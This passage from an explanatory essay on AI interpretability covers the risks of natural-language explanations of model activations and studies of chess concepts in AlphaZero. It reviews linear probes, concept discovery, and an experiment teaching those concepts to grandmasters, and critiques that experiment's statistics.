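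The way people present the method may add to the problem. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and press reports repeated the idea that the method reveals a model's thoughts. Later in the announcement, Anthropic warns that explanations can be wrong and that claims about internal reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text.

Suppose a lender used a language model to assess loans, and an NLA produced this explanation for the refused farmer: "harvest income with monthly repayments; the model suspects hidden debts". She could check the first half against her application, and finding it correct would probably make her more inclined to believe the second half, which might be invented. A heat map would highlight her income and repayment dates, which would tell her less but wouldn't include a claim about hidden debts.

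Heat maps can mislead people too, as Kim and colleagues found with their captioned photographs, so it isn't obvious that prose is worse overall.

Šekrst and Geld support their concern with research on how people explain their own choices. In one experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants then gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected, in wording much like that of genuine explanations. This shows that a fluent reason can be false, but not that readers trust an NLA more than a heat map. The NLA studies don't settle this either, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied mainly on language models as graders and checked only some of the grading themselves, and Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a human reader.

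A direct test would show non-specialists the same model decision with a heat map, an NLA explanation, or an NLA explanation with its unverified clauses marked. Some explanations would contain a false reason, and some heat maps would highlight the wrong inputs. The researchers would measure how often people accepted these errors, how confident they were, and whether the markings made them more careful.

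## Chess concepts taught to grandmasters: explaining what has no name

A natural language autoencoder has to describe an activation in existing words, which is a problem if the network has learned something people have never named. Chess is a good place to look for unnamed concepts because players have spent centuries naming the game's ideas, and DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play far better than any person without being taught any of them. It began with random moves and improved only by playing against itself.

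AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result for the game. The search uses the network to explore many sequences of moves, or "lines", before the program chooses a move.

### Familiar ideas in a self-taught network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first checked how much ordinary chess theory AlphaZero's network contains. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They computed these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games, then trained linear probes to predict them from each layer's activations at many stages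 of AlphaZero's training.

For many concepts, the probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so their later success reflects something the network learned. Accuracy often stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose quickly from layer to layer over roughly the first ten of the 20 layers, then levelled off. A longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R² above 0.75. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead before the search begins.

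The team also measured which concepts best predicted the network's expected result. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, began to matter after about 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility mattered much more from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and found a similar order. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material crudely, and that the later versions differed mainly in how well they handled attacks on the king.

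According to the preprint, a disproportionate number of the concepts that the probes could not read concerned pawns, such as how many stand on squares of the same colour as a bishop. AlphaZero may still represent this information, but too spread out for the probes to read. Their training penalised them for using many activations, and a board usually has more pawns than other pieces. Other concepts were harder to read from late layers than from early ones. For Stockfish's measure of threats, this is either because the network discards the information after using it or because it stores it non-linearly.

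In all 12 of the largest errors where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. McGrath and colleagues think this is because the two programs search differently. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its formula can leave out a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

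Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar fading in another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65%. They call this a drift towards "alien representations", which may be too strong, because a later layer could hold a familiar concept in a form the probes can't detect.

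Still, the later layers of AlphaZero contain a lot that the list of human concepts doesn't cover. When McGrath and colleagues automatically split the activations in those layers into parts, they could not explain most of the parts. To find out what the unexplained parts represent, researchers need a method that doesn't start from a list of named concepts.

### Comparing a good plan with a worse one

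Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, developed such a method. They assume that a concept is a direction v in a layer's activations, and that AlphaZero often prefers one line to another because the preferred line contains more of some concept. They take the line the search chose and a line it considered but rated lower, and record the activations after each move. Then they look for the simplest v that gives the chosen line the higher score throughout:

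minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines, respectively. Minimising the sum of absolute values pushes most entries of v to zero. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

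As written, a list of zeros would satisfy every constraint, so this invented example requires the chosen line to score at least 1 higher. The layer has three neurons, and each line has only one step:

| Line | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| First weaker line | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second weaker line | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 are each 1 higher in the chosen line than in the first weaker line. Either neuron could be the concept, and v = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0, 1, 0) are equally simple. The second comparison rules out neuron 2, which is lower in the chosen line, and leaves (1, 0, 0) as the simplest answer. For the same reason, the real method compares each chosen line with several weaker ones that branch off at different moves.

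Schut and colleagues searched two late layers in which AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In layer 19, for example, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and positions from human games spanned 7,857. The difference is only a hint that the layer holds unfamiliar ideas, because the count also includes variation that has no meaning in chess.

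### Can another network learn it?

Many of the vectors found this way describe familiar ideas or fit only one position. To remove the useless ones, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker player could learn from them, using an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student:

1. Find other positions in which the chosen line also scores higher on v than a weaker line. These are the concept's "prototypes".
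2. As the student, take the latest version of AlphaZero that agrees with the teacher, a stronger version, on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. Train the student on some of the prototypes to match the teacher's move probabilities.
4. Test it on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

For the concepts Schut and colleagues present, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions improved much less. This filtering stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

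Training on the prototypes also improved students at random positions, more than training on random positions did. So part of what a student learned was probably general chess skill rather than the concept itself, which matters for the experiment with people.

The researchers also wanted concepts that were new to humans. They had started with positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late in training. They then checked whether each v was easier to build from directions common in AlphaZero's games or from directions common in human games:

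novelty = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). With k = 1, the human direction leaves a squared error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the novelty is the difference, 0.28. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

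"Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Grandmasters might know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate at the board, and the filter could not separate such ideas from ones they did not know.

### Four champions and their puzzles

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in the first phase. The study had three phases:

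- Before teaching, the players chose a move in each puzzle.
- During teaching, they saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
- After teaching, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random. The players never saw a name or description of any concept, and they wrote down their thoughts in each phase. The paper says each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which apparently counts the first set twice.

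An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match its own counts.

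In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5 and retreated to e3 only after Black chased it away by advancing a pawn to h6. That pawn move weakened the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, usually valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it is not. The value of the sacrifice depends on a detail elsewhere on the board, so a score for each piece would explain the plan poorly.

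A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Players normally avoid such advances because they expose the king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and later called the pawn advance "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The players generally praised the ideas, calling them "clever" and "something new", but also found the positions very complicated. Even after seeing the solution, one described a plan as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

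It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. Much good chess fits that description, and they admit that it may not fully capture the concept. They also compared the vector with known concepts and found a positive link with space, roughly the area of the board that White controls. This link helps relate the concept to familiar ones, but knowing it would not enable anyone to apply the concept in a game.

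### What the players may have learned instead

The scores rose for all four players, but there are several possible reasons. One is that a player who has just seen AlphaZero's answers to a dozen puzzles knows that the natural move is often wrong, and may look for a strange one instead. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the improvement, but argue that players at this level look for surprising moves anyway. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it.

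A control group of grandmasters would have helped. Some of the student networks trained on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. World champions are scarce, but a simpler check would not have required more of them. Each player learned different concepts, so each could also have tried some puzzles for concepts that only another player had studied. If they improved just as much on those, they had probably learned something general about how AlphaZero plays.

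Luck also matters with so few puzzles. A player who normally finds AlphaZero's move 20% of the time would score 0 out of 12 about 7% of the time, and would probably do better on the next set without any teaching. Luck may explain some of the first player's large gain.

The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the gain statistically significant. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, which, with an average gain of 0.85, implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be significant, though much less clearly. A cruder test uses only the ten concepts on which scores changed. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for all 13 results coming from only four people.

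Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. Its results suggest that experts can probably learn something from AlphaZero's lines in a short time, but the evidence that they learned the particular concepts the vectors represent is weaker.

### Examples as the explanation

The explanation in this study was a set of positions with AlphaZero's continuations. The meta-feature didn't need a name, so players couldn't be misled by a bad one, as readers of the "coffee" label could be. The test was also harder than choosing which of two photographs activates a neuron more, because the player had to pick AlphaZero's move from all the legal moves, of which there are often 25 or more.

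The grandmasters didn't need to know about activations or vectors, but the method depended on their skill at seeing a pattern in four examples. They are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and a club player shown the same queen sacrifice might learn only that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen.

A wider audience could learn a simpler meta-feature. A lender could show the refused farmer several past applications with their outcomes and ask her to predict a few more. If she got them right, she would have understood the mismatch between income and repayments, even if she couldn't put it into words.

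*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) tested whether people could recognize and name visual concepts that a network had found for itself. Its 72 participants saw pictures grouped by concept and had to spot the picture that didn't belong, choose another that did, and name the concept in one or two words. Someone who passes the first two tests but fails the third has grasped something without having a name for it.

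Teaching by examples is slow, however. In the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues on "branches" and "water", the 21 initial participants needed 25 minutes on average for two dictionary entries, even with the activation scores simplified to low, medium and high. At that pace, one person would need well over 6,000 hours to cover a dictionary of 32,000 entries. The approach is only practical for a few features that someone has already picked out as worth learning, which is why the filters matter so much.

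The puzzle scores also don't show that the explanation is faithful. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may have reached it by different reasoning, and AlphaZero itself may not rely on v. A more direct test would be to change the activations along v and see whether the plan disappears. McGrath and colleagues warn in their preprint that this might push the network into a state it never normally reaches, making its later computations incoherent.

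Schut and colleagues suggest that their approach could work for other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that agreeing with it more often is usually an improvement. Medicine lacks this advantage. Suppose the eye-disease classifier had learned to recognise the faint mark left by one clinic's camera. Example photographs could teach doctors to notice the mark too. They would then predict the network's grades better and score higher on a test like the grandmasters', but their diagnoses would get worse. A medical version of the study would therefore have to score the doctors against the patients' actual condition, not the network's answers.
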